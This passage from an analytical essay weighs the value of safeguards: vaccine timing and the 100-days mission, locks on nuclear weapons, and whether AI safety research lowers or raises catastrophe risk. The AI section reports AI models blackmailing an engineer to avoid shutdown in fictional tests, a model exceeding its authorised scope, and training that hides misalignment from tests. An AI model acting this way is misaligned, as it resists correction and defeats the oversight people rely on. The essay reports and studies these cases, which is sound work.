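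Based on excess deaths, vaccination saved an estimated 66 lives per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 in low-income ones. The difference per dose was much smaller, with 46 lives saved per 10,000 doses in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. Most of the 24-fold gap per person therefore came from how few doses people in low-income countries received.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, used a later version of the same model to ask what a faster vaccine would have done. They moved the start of vaccination forward by 232 days to 20 April 2020, a hundred days after the genome became public, and left the roll-out as slow and unequal as it really was. The table sets their result beside what Watson and colleagues found for the two coverage targets:

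| Change | Extra lives saved worldwide | Extra lives saved in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination starts 232 days sooner | 8.3 million | 260,000 |
| Every COVAX country reaches 20 percent | 157,000 | 82,000 |
| Every country reaches 40 percent | 599,000 | 200,000 |

Worldwide, the earlier start would have saved about 14 times as many lives as meeting the WHO target, which counts against the view that the early steps matter little compared with delivery. In low-income countries, though, the two changes would have saved similar numbers of lives, because starting sooner does little for a country that then vaccinates very few people. Meeting the 40 percent target there would have more than doubled the number of lives that vaccination saved.

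The worldwide comparison also reflects the age of the people COVID-19 kills. Most are old, and the countries that vaccinated first have more old people. If the disease had killed children and young adults as readily, many more people would have died under the same unequal roll-out.

The estimate for an earlier start counts deaths that happened and that a vaccine might have prevented. Unlike the estimates of total lives saved, it doesn't require guessing how bad 2021 would have been without vaccines. But it relies on uncertain figures for excess deaths and assumes that a vaccine could have passed its trials by April.

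Dividing 8.3 million lives by 232 days gives an average of about 36,000 lives per day. If the stabilised spike brought the whole campaign forward by a month, it saved about a million lives. The month is a guess based on how soon AstraZeneca's vaccine followed Pfizer's. The daily average also hides variation, since each day gained saved more lives during a large wave than between waves. But the spike research could have had an effect this large only because factories, clinics and governments then delivered billions of doses.

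Better delivery would also have made an earlier start more valuable. When Barnsley and colleagues added unlimited manufacturing and stronger health systems to the earlier start, the lives saved rose from 8.3 million to 11 million. When they let governments lift restrictions as more people got vaccinated, the earlier start saved only 5.8 million lives, but countries spent 12,600 fewer days in total under restrictions. Governments would have given up nearly a third of the extra safety in return for open schools and businesses. This is also risk compensation, though many people would think it a reasonable exchange.

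Humanity would survive a disease that could kill everyone if enough people in enough places were protected before exposure. A roll-out that reached one person in twenty might therefore prevent extinction even though most people died, so lives saved would be a poor measure of success. Timing would matter even more than it did in 2020. People could wait 332 days for a COVID-19 vaccine because the disease killed fewer than one in a hundred of those it infected, and hospitals, factories and governments kept working.

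### A vaccine in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For COVID-19, 267 of the 332 days came after the first trial dose, so most of the reduction would have to come from faster testing, manufacturing and approval.

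CEPI plans to do more of that work before an outbreak. Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation* describes its "prototype-pathogen" approach. Researchers study the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic and develop vaccines against representative members. They learn which protein to target and how to keep it stable, and regulators get used to the method. When a new virus from one of these families appears, the researchers change the target and keep the rest. MERS served as the unplanned prototype for COVID-19.

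CEPI's strategy runs from 2027 to 2031 and needs $3.6 billion. CEPI had $1.1 billion of that when it announced the plan in February 2026. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* reports that CEPI wants guaranteed access to factories that could make one to two billion doses.

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of Congo soon tested how much faster the world could now respond. The virus is a less familiar relative of the Ebola virus that struck West Africa in 2014. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) says that volunteers received the first trial doses 80 days after officials reported the first case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. The Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for one of the trials.

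A hundred days after an international emergency was declared, there was still no approved vaccine. By 13 September the virus had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 reported deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). Lurie and Kelland add that local surveillance and contact tracing were too weak for an effective roll-out even if a vaccine had been ready.

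Both of them work for CEPI, which was asking for $128 million in emergency funding for these vaccines, so they had reason to stress the progress and the need for money. The dates are easy to check, however, and the 2026 response compares less well with the COVID-19 response than with the one in West Africa. China reported its first COVID-19 cases to the WHO on 31 December 2019, and the first trial dose followed 76 days later. By that measure, the 2026 response was no faster than the 2020 one, although Bundibugyo threatened far fewer people and attracted far less money.

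### Does the capability decay?

Some of what the world gained from COVID-19 will last. The proline method is published, so anyone will be able to use it in 2040 whatever happens to research budgets. But factories, trained staff and trial clinics last only while somebody pays for them. CEPI (2026) says that keeping the ability to make a vaccine quickly requires "steady investment". In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million, about a tenth of the $2.5 billion that CEPI was seeking.

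By contrast, the US government in 2025 cancelled more than $700 million of funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, which uses the same mRNA technology as the company's COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI then gave $54.3 million towards late-stage development, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). That is less than 8 percent of the cancelled funding. In August 2025 the US health department also began winding down 22 other mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

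The cuts don't erase what scientists already know about mRNA, and companies that sell COVID-19 vaccines every winter have their own reasons to keep their factories running as long as people keep buying.

Public trust in vaccines may fall faster than the science improves. Richard Hatchett, who leads CEPI, told reporters that anti-vaccine sentiment could reduce uptake in a future pandemic. The US government has also ended its funding for Gavi, which helps buy vaccines for the poorest countries. Laboratories may therefore get faster while delivery, which already failed poorer countries in 2021, gets worse. If half the population refuses a vaccine that arrives in 100 days, it could save fewer lives than one that takes 200 days but that nearly everyone accepts.

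### Locks on nuclear weapons

Health officials can track vaccine coverage by counting doses, but a government could install locks on all its nuclear weapons and still have little idea how much protection they give.

In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where a thief, a rogue officer or an allied government might have tried to use one without permission. Fred Iklé of RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, studied this danger in October 1958. He proposed putting locks on the weapons and adding more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside an authorised use, according to *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, an entry in the online archive The President and the Bomb.

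Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, turned the idea into a prototype and showed it to Congress in 1961. The lock blocks the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. Military leaders worried that a weapon would not work in a war because the code had not arrived, and they thought readiness was more important than safety. The name "permissive action link" replaced an earlier one that had sounded too restrictive to them.

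On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came less than four years after Iklé's study, which is quick for a safeguard that began as an argument on paper. But it was an order to buy devices, needed extra money from Congress, and did not cover weapons outside NATO commands. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a memorandum from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority, and a separate one from that August about locks for Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some shorter-range weapons still had no lock.

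Partial coverage is a more serious weakness for locks than for vaccines. A vaccinated person is safer even if the neighbours refuse the vaccine, but a lock on one weapon doesn't stop a thief from using another. Suppose 90 percent of the weapons at a base have working locks. If a thief takes one at random, the chance that he can use it falls from 100 to 10 percent. If he knows which ones have no lock, he takes one of those, and the locks on the rest don't protect against him.

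### Eight zeros

Minuteman crews had to unlock their missiles electronically from an underground control centre before launching them. Bruce Blair worked in one of these centres in the early 1970s, where he was responsible for ten missiles and backup for forty more, according to the National Park Service. He later said the code was 00000000. Blair (2015) repeats the claim that until 1977 crews had to set a panel to eight zeros before turning their launch keys, and adds that every crew knew the code.

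The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. The Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014), but Blair stood by his account.

The two statements contradict each other, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. Blair had done the job himself, but he was recalling it decades later, when he was campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons. The Air Force had access to the records but also had a reputation to protect. In the sentence it sent to Congress, it denied that the code was all zeros but did not say what the code was or who knew it.

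The lock's protection depended more on who knew the code than on what the code was. A stranger with one guess at a random eight-digit code has a one in 100 million chance of getting it right, but an officer who already knows the code can enter it as easily as eight zeros. If crews had the code in advance, the lock could not stop the people best placed to launch a missile without orders, leaving only other precautions, such as the need for two officers to turn their keys together. In the formula for a step's contribution, the probability of deployment would have been 1, but the strength of the safeguard against that threat would have been close to zero.

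According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might delay an authorised one. This is plausible given how military leaders had reacted to the locks in Europe. To see why a commander might think that way, suppose (the figures are invented) that a secret code would lower the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but would add a 2 percent chance that the missiles failed to launch when ordered. An officer whose job is to make sure they launch would probably worry more about the 2 percent.

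For everyone else, the code would probably be worth having. Even an unreliable deterrent can work, but a single unauthorised launch could start the war the missiles are meant to prevent.

Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes that crews need to enable and launch a Minuteman, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. How much this lowers the risk cannot be measured, because no unauthorised launch is known from before or after 1977. If Blair was right, an inspector who counted locks in 1970 would have concluded that the whole Minuteman force was protected, and would have learned otherwise only by asking a crew whether they could unlock a missile without calling anyone.

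## Safety research on artificial intelligence

A vaccine design protects nobody until factories make the doses and clinics give them. Findings about how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe may spread more easily, because a developer that learns how to stop its systems from deceiving people can train every later system the same way. Knowledge in this field therefore seems to be almost a safeguard in itself. But some people who worry about AI argue that safety research can raise the risk, because developers release a system sooner when it seems safe.

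AI safety researchers who work on existential risk usually worry that people will irreversibly lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Research to prevent this includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system) and testing.

### Halving the hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable systems and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard (the monthly rate at which catastrophe may occur) of every system the company runs from then on:

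hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in operation, so it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both hazards, because e^(−0.69) is about one half.

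Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. The regulator permits 0.0492, so the hazard has to fall 57-fold, or about 5.8 halvings. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months. With the 5 percent that Gan assumes companies normally devote to safety, it would take almost four years. Twenty times the computing power makes learning less than three times as fast, because he assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

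The regulator also sets a deadline of 30 months, which allows 18 months for development at full speed and 12 months of delay before a rival could catch up. Meeting the other limit takes 17.2 months of safety research, or 57 percent of the 30 months, so nobody can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. The true threshold is higher, because a company also needs some of the 30 months for development.

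Gan finds a plan that works. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its systems at the original pace, using only part of a computing supply that has quadrupled in the meantime. The plan works only if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

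Delay alone does not reduce risk in this model. Gan examines a rule that cuts the share of computing power for building more capable systems from 50 to 7.7 percent and raises the share for safety research to 25 percent. Under this rule, development takes 30 months. If the safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems operate for longer.

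### Forecasts in place of measurements

The analysis here depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan writes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. He takes five judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. There would be three leading companies, and if those three stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent.

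Gan calculates the productivity of research from that fall. He treats the cap as a year's pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent probability to 0.511. The year's wait adds 0.018, so the research done in that year must multiply all later hazard by (0.511 − 0.018) / 1.386 = 0.356, which is a reduction of 8.3 percent a month. If the forecasters had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the result would have been 3.6 percent a month, and no plan could have met the ceiling within 30 months.

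The 2.9 months per halving is a forecast of how well a kind of regulation would work, converted into units of research. Gan says his numbers show what the forecasters' judgements imply and are not estimates.

Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites another forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. His 57-fold reduction stays the same at those lower figures, but only because he lowers the permitted hazard in proportion. If the danger were smaller and the regulator still permitted a hazard of 0.0492 a month, the company would need less safety knowledge.

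### Danger that the knowledge does not reach

In Gan's equation, safety knowledge protects people as soon as researchers have it, without anyone having to decide to use a finding, pay for it or adapt it to a new system. This is equivalent to setting the probability of deployment to 1 in the earlier formula for a safeguard's contribution.

Suppose instead that the 57-fold reduction applies to only 90 percent of the hazard, because some developers ignore the research or some systems don't respond to it. The remaining hazard is 0.9/57 + 0.1 = 0.116 of the original, so the total falls about 8.6-fold instead of 57-fold. The next table applies the same calculation to other shares, starting from Gan's final hazard of 2.82 a month:

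| Share of the hazard that the knowledge reaches | Total reduction | Hazard left, per month | Probability of catastrophe in one month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57-fold | 0.049 | 5% |
| 99% | 37-fold | 0.077 | 7% |
| 90% | 8.6-fold | 0.33 | 28% |
| Two-thirds | 2.9-fold | 0.97 | 62% |

In the last row, three companies are equally dangerous and one ignores the research. Once more than about 1.8 percent of the hazard comes from companies that don't use the research, only wider adoption can meet the ceiling, however much more research is done.

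Knowledge can also go out of date. In one of Gan's variations, half of it is no longer useful by the time systems reach their final capability. In that case, his plan of learning first depends on safety research being more productive than the forecasters' judgements imply.

### From experiments to released models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published enough about its safety research to show how far some findings progressed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), reported that Claude could do a kind of alignment research by itself. The researchers gave it ten faults to fix, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each fault, Claude searched the literature, proposed a way of training a small model, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to choose its next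 attempt.

According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test that Claude had not been working towards. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The title of the team's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to well-characterized failures. This limit matters because Claude can improve a score only if somebody has already worked out how to measure the fault.

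The team then ran a test closer to a real product, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, using about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the usual training, scored 72 percent.

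This was a prototype, because the version of the model released to the public had the usual training. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary reports that the company put the new fixes into a released model, and both describe practical use as something that may come soon. Anthropic has released other models since, but that doesn't show that they contain the fixes. Chen and colleagues also had not tested whether the improvements survive the long further training that a commercial model goes through.

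An earlier experiment shows why that test matters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude looking for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and Claude reached 0.97 after another five days. But that result was on small models, and when Anthropic applied the best method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, in its production training, it found no statistically significant improvement. Later attempts may do better, since Anthropic tested only one method and used a simple measure of performance.

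Some research has been applied to released models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour in Anthropic's own models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, which had been enough for models that only talked to people but not for models that could use software tools and act on their own. This is a real case of safety knowledge losing value as capability advances, as in Gan's variation.

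The team first tried training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient remedy was to train the model on conversations quite unlike the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth of the data.

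Anthropic says it used methods from this work, along with more ordinary improvements, in training its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and that those models behave substantially better. The evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and it is hard to tell how much each method contributed. Still, it is evidence that the methods were adopted within about a year of the original finding.

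Good test results can also make people seem better protected than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the blackmail test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on something close to its test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

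Newer models are not safer in every respect either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the safeguards the company adds to its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The danger here is mainly misuse by people, which Gan's model leaves out, but the result shows that a developer can know how to make its models refuse and still release one that refuses less often.

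### Tests that change a decision

Safety research can also protect people by finding a fault without fixing it, provided that somebody acts on the finding. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model, the tests prevented any risk the release would have added, for as long as the company holds it back. Withholding the release does not remove the dangers of using the model inside the company.

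At other times a finding changes only the estimate of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic says that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The chance of catastrophe may have been just as high under the old rating. The company still released Fable 5.1 for general use.

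Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard first and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. The delay is closer to Gan's plan of learning first, since the company is using the time to apply and improve safeguards before it trains a more capable model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not an example of a test result stopping a project.

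Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. More importantly, the law would let regulators, and not just the developer, act on the results by blocking training they considered too dangerous.

### How a safer system can raise the risk

The case for worrying about safety research starts from a developer that will release a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is under 10 percent. Suppose it underestimates the danger, and that research makes the system safer by a third:

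| | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| True risk if released | 30% | 20% |
| Risk the developer believes in | 12% | 8% |
| Decision | Hold back | Release |
| Risk people actually face | 0% | 20% |

The research worked, and it did not make the developer more overconfident, because the true risk was two and a half times the developer's estimate both before and after. But in a form of risk compensation, the research lowered the estimate enough for the developer to deploy the system, which raised the risk from zero to 20 percent.

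Correcting the developer's estimate would prevent this release, because the developer would have held back both times if it had known that the risks were 30 and 20 percent. Research that measures danger accurately is therefore safer in this example than research that reduces it, which is a reason to do both together.

Even accurate estimates don't remove the problem entirely. If the true risk had fallen from 12 to 8 percent and the developer had known it, the release would still have exposed everyone to an 8 percent risk they would not otherwise have faced. The developer might think the benefits justify the risk, but it would collect much of the profit, while the rest of humanity would bear most of the loss.

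The zero in the table is correct only if nobody releases the unimproved system. A rival might release it, or the developer might lose patience. Let r be the probability that somebody eventually releases a system with a 30 percent risk if the research never happens, and assume that the first release settles the outcome. The risk is then 30r percent without the research and 20 percent with it, so the research lowers the risk if r is above two-thirds. If r is 0.9, the risk falls from 27 to 20 percent, and if r is 0.3, it rises from 9 to 20 percent.

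The benefit of safety research depends partly on how hard companies are competing. When several can build similar systems, one company's restraint may delay a release by only a few months, and making the system safer is probably worth losing that delay. The objection that safety research leads to earlier releases is much stronger when one company is well ahead and would otherwise wait.

### Earlier release or better systems

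The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a related argument about research on keeping systems reliable in situations unlike those of their training. He thinks reliability dominates decisions about releasing technology so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough, better research leads to an earlier release, but the system is no more reliable when released. Critch thinks the field's direct contribution to humanity's survival is small, partly because he expects much of the danger to come from how AI systems affect one another and society, even when each does what its owner wants. He still considers the field a good education for researchers who care about existential risk and does not want people to avoid it.

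His argument depends on what companies are waiting for. They might instead weigh reliability against speed and usefulness, and accept less of one in return for more of another. Suppose that a system's usefulness improves by 10 points a year, and that research raises the yearly improvement in reliability from 5 points to 10:

| When the company releases | Release without the research | Release with the research |
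|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 50 | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 5, reliability 50 |
| When reliability and usefulness add up to 150 | Year 10, reliability 50 | Year 7.5, reliability 75 |

Under Critch's assumption, the research only brings the release forward by five years, which people might have used to prepare in other ways. Under the alternative assumption, it brings the release forward by two and a half years but also makes the system 50 percent more reliable. Real companies probably fall between the two, and nobody has measured where.

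Gan's risk ceiling has a similar effect by design. When the ceiling limits a company's speed, more safety knowledge lets it develop faster while the monthly hazard stays the same. The total risk can still fall because the company spends fewer months at the limit. At his ceiling of 0.0492 a month, the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent over twenty months and 39 percent over ten. This benefit depends on his assumption that the danger ends when development does. If most of the danger comes after the final system's release, finishing development sooner reduces the total risk only slightly.

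It also matters whether AI systems fail gradually or suddenly. Suppose a safe system has to meet ten requirements, and research raises the number it meets from two to six. If failures are gradual and each requirement removes a tenth of the danger, the danger falls from 80 to 40 percent of what it would be if the system met none. Smaller failures along the way also warn developers about what is still wrong. If instead the system is safe only when it meets all ten, the research has removed none of the danger, but it may have removed the visible failures that were putting customers off, leaving the developer with a product it can sell and fewer reasons to doubt it.

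Some research is less likely to hasten a release because companies have little use for it yet. A company that sells AI models will try to stop them from insulting customers whether or not anyone worries about extinction, so an outside researcher working on the same problem adds little and may just speed up the product. Theory about systems far more capable than today's doesn't help sell anything now, and any company could use the results without paying for them, so much of it might never happen unless people do it for other reasons. But theory could also hasten a release if it turned out to be the last thing a nearly finished but still dangerous system needed.

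Some methods improve a safety score only because they make the system more capable in general, and a more capable system may be more dangerous. As a partial remedy, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and general ability, and to prefer methods that improve safety while leaving general ability about the same. Chen and colleagues instead rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

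The proposal would stop people from presenting ordinary progress in AI as safety work. However, it doesn't address the objection about release decisions, since the system in the 30 percent example might have become safer without becoming more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead to earlier release. They thought this concern was less pressing in 2022, when many companies had no credible safety effort, but advised the field to keep guarding against the problem.

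### If only careful companies adopt the research

The 57-fold example treated a company that ignores safety research as a gap in coverage, but such a company might also gain an advantage over those that use the research. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay, argues that cautious companies adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The essay argues that the reckless companies then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research, until one of them is in the lead.

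Safety research could raise existential risk if it slowed a cautious company enough, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if a cautious company is first to build a very powerful system, and 40 percent if a reckless one is. If they are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 25 percent. Now suppose that research halves the cautious company's risk to 5 percent but also slows it down. The overall risk still falls as long as the cautious company keeps at least a 43 percent chance of being first. If that chance drops to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 29.5 percent.

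The essay calls its claim that caution slows companies down perhaps its weakest premise. Anthropic's delay is some evidence for the claim. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the automated fix for Opus 4.8 took 60 hours and 2,400 examples, and Anthropic has published the software for others to use. A company would not have to be very cautious to adopt a fix that takes so little time and data, especially if its customers dislike being deceived.

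The essay lists several other ways its argument could be wrong. Even the worst companies may adopt some safety research, investors and business customers may prefer safer products, and a reckless company may lose more time to its own accidents than a careful one spends on testing. The essay recommends more spending on lobbying and policy to hold every company to the same standards, preferably without cutting research. Companies would still need research to know which standards to meet.

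### Direct and diffuse effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to ask all safety research to show that it directly reduces a risk. Research has a direct effect when it fixes a particular way a system can fail, for example by training a model not to blackmail people. It has a diffuse effect when it changes the conditions that make many failures more or less likely. Their examples of these conditions include how much an organisation's staff care about safety, what safety features cost, how many people and computers the safety team has, whether competition pushes managers to cut corners, and what the law requires. They borrow this approach from engineers who study complex systems, where accidents often have many interacting causes and no single root cause.

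Diffuse effects can be larger than direct ones when adoption is poor. Suppose a method reduces the hazard it reaches 57-fold but reaches only 60 percent of the total, leaving 41 percent of the original hazard. Doubling the method's strength would lower the remaining hazard by only half a percentage point. Making the method cheap enough to reach 80 percent of the total would lower it from 41 to 21 percent, without any new discovery about how to make AI safe.

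Early work can have diffuse effects that later work can't. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Defense Department, that about 75 percent of the decisions that matter for safety are made early in a system's development. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, which still causes problems today. Adding a safety feature late can cost much more, and sometimes it isn't feasible.

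Unused research can also become useful in a crisis, when governments and companies have to act quickly and tend to choose from the ideas already available. A method for detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems may have no legal force today, but if it is simple and reliable when an accident happens, a government could require it within months. Chlorine chemistry played a similar role once the British team had found the ozone hole.

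Almost anyone can claim diffuse effects. A researcher whose method no company uses can still say that the work improved the field's understanding or culture, and the claim would be hard to disprove. The checks that separated the ozone theory from nuclear winter, such as whether a known decision depended on the research, are useful here too. Anthropic's changes to its safety training after the blackmail tests come close to passing them. For most AI safety research, nobody has published that kind of evidence.
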